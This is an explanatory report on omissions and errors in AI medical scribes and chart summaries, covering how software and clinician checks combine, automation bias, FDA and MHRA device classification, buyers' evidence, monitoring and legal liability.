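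Clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study took about 11.4 minutes to review a document without CARE. At that speed, 299 notes would take about 57 hours. A large hospital could spare that time once a year, but would find it harder to repeat the audit for every department and every software update.

### Combining a machine check with a clinician

If neither software nor clinicians catch most omissions, using both should help. In the earlier case of 1,000 scribe notes, 154 have an omission. A machine check that finds 36.9% of them catches 57 and leaves 97. If the clinicians who sign the notes catch 30% of the rest, they find another 29, and about 68 notes still have an omission. The 30% is a guess, close to the share of planted errors that physicians caught in AI-drafted replies to patients.

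The result depends heavily on whether the two checks are independent, that is, whether clinicians are as likely to catch an omission the software missed as one it found.

| Who checks | Notes that still have an omission |
|---|---|
| Clinicians only, catching 30% | 108 |
| Software only, catching 36.9% | 97 |
| Both, independently | 68 |
| Both, but clinicians catch only 10% of what the software misses | 87 |
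| Both, but clinicians catch only what the software also finds | 97 |

Independence is doubtful. Some omissions are easier for both clinicians and software to notice, such as a missing diagnosis that was the main subject of the visit. Automation bias may also lead clinicians to check less carefully when the software flags nothing. About half of the software's flags in this example are wrong, so clinicians may start to dismiss them. If they dismissed a quarter of the correct flags, up to 14 more omissions would get through.

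Bedi and colleagues' study, however, suggests that CARE's flags did not make clinicians careless. The software left 43.3% of omissions unflagged, and clinicians using it found about half of these (22.3% of all omissions). Clinicians without CARE found almost the same share of omissions overall (50.4%). But only three clinicians took part, and finding omissions was their assigned task.

Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. A machine check that reads the transcript can't find a symptom that the speech recognition missed, but the clinician may remember the patient mentioning it.

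Combined checks also take time, and the amount depends on what the flag contains. This table uses the detection and false-alarm rates that Fox and colleagues measured on real scribes' notes. The review times are assumptions of eight minutes to reread a transcript and one minute to check a flag that names the missing fact.

| Check on 1,000 notes | Notes to review | Reviewer's time | Omissions found |
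|---|---|---|---|
| Reread every transcript | 1,000 | 133 hours | 154 at most |
| Single prompt, which gives only a score | 505 | 67 hours | 131 at most |
| Pipeline, which names the missing fact | 270 | 4.5 hours | 80 at most |

The pipeline finds fewer omissions, but a reviewer spends only about three minutes per omission found, compared with 31 minutes using the single prompt and 52 minutes rereading everything. A clinician who remembers the visit could work faster with any of these methods.

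## Regulation and legal responsibility

Regulators in the United States and Britain do not apply medical device rules to most software that only summarizes, partly because a clinician is supposed to be able to check its output. That reasoning is weaker if clinicians miss many errors in AI drafts.

Medical device status matters because it brings in third-party oversight. The maker of a higher-risk device usually has to satisfy a regulator or an independent certifier before selling it, and must report serious incidents afterward. A tool without that status is still subject to other rules, including privacy and negligence law.

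### Whether a summarizer is a medical device

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in guidance from January 2026. The current version, dated January 29, replaced one from January 6, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the consultancy Innolitics.

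Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance does not directly address clinical documentation assistants, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from the FDA's general explanations, not rulings.

| Criterion | Chart summary | Ambient scribe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not process or analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing | Met if the tool uses written reports and single test results, but not if it interprets the scan itself | Probably met, unless the tool also analyzes the patient's voice for signs of disease |
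| 2. Displays or analyzes medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports or provides recommendations to a clinician, without replacing the clinician's judgment | Probably met, since the FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" here | Probably met if the tool drafts a note and leaves treatment decisions to the clinician |
| 4. Lets the clinician independently review the basis for any recommendation | Uncertain | More likely to be met, because the clinician heard the conversation |

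The fourth criterion is the hardest for a chart summary to meet. The FDA recommends that software identify the information it used and warn the clinician about missing or corrupted data. It also recommends that the software's recommendations rest on "inputs that do not omit material information". In the earlier example, the software used 4 of the 359 notes in the chart of the woman with the painful knee and never reached the one about her bleeding ulcer. Her doctor could confirm every sentence through its source link, but could not judge the basis of the summary without knowing that the software had skipped 355 notes.

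A vendor could reply that the criterion concerns recommendations, and a list of a patient's medications isn't a recommendation. The FDA's two examples of patient summaries don't settle the point, because neither closely resembles condensing ten years of notes. One is software that suggests assessments before a patient leaves the hospital, and the other gathers possible care instructions for discharge papers.

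The FDA also does not consider software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. An emergency physician with 20 minutes per patient may not have time for that review. But the test depends on intended use, so a vendor could describe the same summary as a general aid to reading charts.

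A separate exemption covers software that stores, converts or displays electronic records equivalent to a paper chart. According to FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records?*, software loses this exemption if its maker intends it to interpret or analyze records for diagnosis or treatment. A chart summary displays part of the record, but choosing which notes matter for a breathless patient could count as analysis. A summarizer that fails both exemptions would be a device only if it also had a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment.

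British officials have changed their position on summarizing. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals that scribes that summarized conversations, and did not only transcribe them, would probably count as medical devices. On July 29, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, published guidance that mostly reversed this. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) classifies nine example products, including these seven:

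| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a hospital summary or letter, using the patient's record, for a clinician to review | No |
| Puts details from the consultation into problem and medication lists for a clinician to confirm | No |
| Summarizes a consultation and offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
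| Only summarizes a consultation, but the maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| Saves its transcript and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

Software legally counts as a medical device based on the purpose its manufacturer claims, so the same software can be a device or not depending on how it is advertised. The MHRA writes that unintended outputs, such as hallucinations, do not inherently give a product a new purpose. A scribe that drops the word "null" from a test result, as in Healthwatch's case, can therefore remain an administrative tool even though the patient ends up with a false diagnosis.

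None of the MHRA's examples is a chart summary that a doctor reads before a visit but never signs. The closest is the drafted hospital summary, which a clinician must review and edit before it counts as finished. A problem with a chart summary may first show up in the doctor's decision.

Stanciuc writes that the MHRA has not classified AI scribes as medical devices and that none of the 27 products in use in England is regulated as one. This goes further than the MHRA's guidance, which gives examples but does not classify named products. In its letter to hospitals about the guidance, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England also says only that "some" products are exempt.

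*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of AI scribes on sale to British clinicians, found nine whose makers claimed they were Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. Six of the nine were on the MHRA's register. Class I status is little evidence of accuracy, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body.

Northern Ireland follows the European Union's device law, which classifies software differently. Under rule 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally belongs in Class IIa or higher. The rule applies only to software that is a medical device, so the maker's intended purpose matters there too. The EU's AI Act partly depends on the same classification, because it treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment.

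Australia had not settled its approach to AI scribes by early 2026. Its device regulator had indicated in July 2025 that it wanted to review them, according to The Medical Republic's *NHS gives the go ahead to 19 AI scribes*.

### How the FDA's view of automation bias changed

According to the FDA, automation bias can lead clinicians to make two kinds of error: following incorrect advice (commission) and failing to act because nothing prompted them to (omission). Both are errors by the clinician rather than the software, but a gap in a summary can cause an error of omission. A doctor who never asks about ulcers because the summary lists none has made this kind of error.

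The 2022 guidance, which Innolitics has also transcribed, describes the bias in the same way, but the FDA now draws different conclusions from it.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the FDA discusses automation bias | Mainly under criterion 3 | Under criterion 4 |
| What makes the bias more likely | A single suggested answer, or an urgent decision | An urgent decision |
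| Software that recommends one option | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Software for urgent decisions | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4 |

In 2022, the FDA warned that clinicians were more likely to accept a single selected output without questioning it than a list of options or "complete information for the user to consider". This concern fits chart summaries quite well, because they give the reader one account of the patient instead of the complete chart. The 2026 guidance no longer contains this warning.

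The change probably makes little difference to tools that only summarize, because the FDA listed patient summaries under criterion 3 in both versions. It matters more when a summary includes a diagnosis. One of the new examples is software that condenses a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software if a clinician reviews, revises and finalizes the text.

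*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises life sciences companies on regulation, calls the FDA's concern about automation bias controversial and points out that the FDA supports it with only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. Better evidence now exists, including the experiments in which physicians and radiologists followed planted errors. But those experiments don't support the FDA's decision to concentrate on urgency. The radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms even though no patient was waiting, so clinicians may need more than time to resist a convincing mistake.

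### What evidence buyers receive

When a summarizer isn't a regulated device, the hospital or clinic that buys it must largely judge for itself whether the summarizer is accurate enough.

The federal program that certifies record software gives American buyers some help. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers must provide detailed information about predictive decision-support tools, including AI, supplied as part of certified software. Officials call this information the "model card". Because the requirement applies to decision-support tools, a chart summary inside certified record software may need a model card, while a scribe sold separately probably wouldn't.

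The Trump administration wants to abolish the model card requirement. Under a proposed rule, HTI-5, the federal health technology office (ASTP/ONC) would remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one that contains this requirement. The office published the proposal on December 29, 2025, and set a comment deadline of February 27, 2026 (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). In late August 2026, it still listed the rule as a proposal.

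The office cites the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The criticism is fair if the cards are judged as a bedside safeguard, because a card describes a model in general and could not warn a doctor that a particular summary left out an ulcer. The cards are more useful to hospitals deciding what to buy, particularly small ones that can't run their own tests.

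England requires additional safety documents, whether or not a product is a medical device. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes two clinical safety standards, one for the supplier and one for the organization that uses the product. The organization has to write a safety case, which argues with evidence that the product is safe enough for its intended use. It also has to keep a log of hazards, such as missing critical information, and plan how it will monitor them. Pilots must meet the same requirements and can last no longer than four months.

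NHS England tells buyers to ask suppliers about their rates of errors and omissions, but it leaves each buyer to define its own measures of accuracy. Two hospitals could therefore set the same target but measure accuracy very differently. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, the share of notes judged to contain an error rose from 28% to 97% when the same reviewer followed a more lenient rule for accepting proposed errors.

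The national registry of self-certified suppliers doesn't solve this problem, because NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and doesn't endorse any of the products. When the registry opened, critics quoted by The Medical Republic objected to an "impulsive rollout of 19 medical devices that have not undergone evaluation". Six months later, the MHRA decided that many such products were not medical devices.

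Individual clinicians don't always do the checks this system expects. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which only 66% of family doctors had read their scribe's terms and conditions, and 59% routinely asked patients for consent.

Ontario's experience suggests that official recommendations can give false reassurance. The province's auditor general tested AI scribes that the government had recommended to doctors and found that they invented referrals for blood tests and therapy, got drug names wrong and missed important mental health details. Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026) quotes the audit's warning that such errors could "potentially result in inadequate or harmful treatment".

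The auditor made ten recommendations, including live demonstrations during procurement and tests for bias before the government awards contracts. The government accepted nine, according to The Slop, an AI-run news site and so a weak source for the details. A live demonstration would expose an AI scribe that invents referrals. To find omissions, the buyer would also need a scripted consultation and a list of the facts the note should contain.

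### Who watches the tools in use

The manufacturer of a medical device must keep monitoring it after sale. In Britain, this includes reporting to the MHRA any serious incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health. If an AI scribe isn't a medical device, most of the monitoring falls to the hospital or clinic.

NHS England recommends that organizations audit their notes, review incident reports and analyze their own data independently of the supplier's. The July 2026 letter adds that contracts should let the buyer audit the product and respond to changes, including updates to the AI model. This is sensible because an update can change what a scribe leaves out without changing anything the clinician sees. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, may also check whether staff have had training and know how to report problems.

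The national regulator, the MHRA, received only five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card system in the 12 months to early May, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of a *Health Service Journal* report. They concerned incorrect information, patients' consent and problems saving files. Experts told the journal that they would have expected more, and that many providers didn't know about the system or were too busy to use it.

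Five reports are therefore almost no evidence of how often scribes cause harm. A clinician has to notice an error before reporting it, so omissions are probably the errors least likely to be reported. The MHRA's new guidance could reduce the number of reports further without any improvement in safety, because staff have less reason to use a device-reporting system for products that aren't devices. NHS England directs safety concerns to hospitals' own incident systems, which feed a national database.

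England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) began investigating hospitals' use of AI scribes in summer 2026. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes its concern that adoption is accelerating while "the safety implications are not fully understood". HSSIB also found signs that hospitals' processes for recognizing and reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that new risks were being identified.

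A national commission on AI in healthcare has recommended that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people use a product and make mistakes with it. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI* welcomes the idea. But the recommendation concerns software and AI-enabled devices. If the MHRA limited the guidance to products it regulates, it would not cover most AI scribes, whose safety depends heavily on how carefully people read the drafts.

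Members of the public who took part in a discussion exercise in March 2026 wanted national bodies to check the accuracy of AI scribes' output, as well as data security and staff training, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026). Newton's Tree, the healthcare AI company that commissioned the exercise, may benefit if hospitals have to monitor their AI tools more closely.

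### Who answers for an error

In a joint letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell hospital boards that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving AI text before anyone relies on it for patient care. That makes the clinician responsible for the note but doesn't settle who would pay compensation. NHS England's guidance describes liability for AI tools as "complex and largely uncharted, with limited case law to provide clarity".

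The hospital or practice may have to pay even if the software caused the error. Under English law, it owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which means it can't escape responsibility by handing part of their care to someone else. NHS England warns that liability may fall on the organization if nobody can establish who else was at fault, or if the supplier has too little insurance or doesn't accept full responsibility. The organization could then try to recover the money from the supplier, which is easier if the contract sets out who is responsible for what.

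Contracts also need to cover changes the hospital makes. Suppose a clinic writes its own note template and leaves out the heading for past drug reactions. If the scribe then leaves out an ulcer caused by ibuprofen, the supplier can argue that the clinic's template caused the omission.

American malpractice law varies by state. In Texas, Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review all records created with AI and tell patients that they use it. Because the provision concerns diagnosis, it may not cover an AI scribe that only drafts notes.

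The invented woman's case shows how hard it could be to assign fault. She tells one doctor about her bleeding ulcer, the scribe leaves it out and the doctor signs the note. A month later, a second doctor sees no mention of an ulcer in an AI summary of her chart and prescribes an anti-inflammatory, and she bleeds again.

- The first doctor signed an incomplete note, but could say that the draft looked complete.
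- The second doctor could have asked her about ulcers or searched the older notes, but could say that the chart and the summary agreed.
- The practice chose the software and decided how many patients each doctor saw.
- The supplier's product dropped the fact, but its contract probably required a clinician to check every draft.

Evidence may also be hard to find if the practice has deleted the recording or the record software never stored the AI summary. NHS England recommends designing these processes to be traceable so that an organization can establish who was responsible.

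### Whether a signature is enough

One argument for relying on a signature is that the patient needs to know which person is responsible for the note. The clinician was in the room, has a professional duty to keep accurate records and can correct the draft before it does any harm. On the same principle, clinicians have long signed notes that human scribes and typists prepared. Another argument is that clinicians would have less reason to read carefully if the supplier were liable for every mistake.

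Doctors and patient advocates have criticized the MHRA's decision, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. They argue that it endangers patients and leaves doctors to judge a product's accuracy without any training. Training might not be enough either, since the physicians who were misled by planted ChatGPT errors had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

Time is a bigger problem, because a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need 160 minutes to read a 2,000-word transcript of each visit. Few employers will schedule that. If the doctor signs from memory instead, the signature shows who is responsible for the note, but not that anyone checked it against the transcript.

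The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from its exemption because a clinician without time can't review the basis for the advice. The same reasoning applies to a doctor with ten notes to sign before going home, although the FDA does not apply it there. The MHRA calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and expects manufacturers to reduce risks through design first. An instruction to check every draft is closer to a warning than to a design change.

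It is reasonable for the clinician who signs to answer to the patient, but that doesn't mean the clinician should bear all the liability for an error. The clinician is best placed to catch a treatment plan that contradicts what they just told the patient. The supplier is best placed to stop its software from leaving allergies out of summaries, since one change to a prompt can affect every clinic. Only the employer can schedule time for checking.

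An employer could also reduce the checking by using software that identifies what a note is missing. At the rates Fox and colleagues measured on scribes' notes, the software would raise about five flags in a day of 20 visits. Checking them at a minute each would take about five minutes instead of 160. The doctor would still sign some incomplete notes, because the software found only about half of the notes with omissions, and the employer would have to decide in advance who is responsible for the ones it misses.
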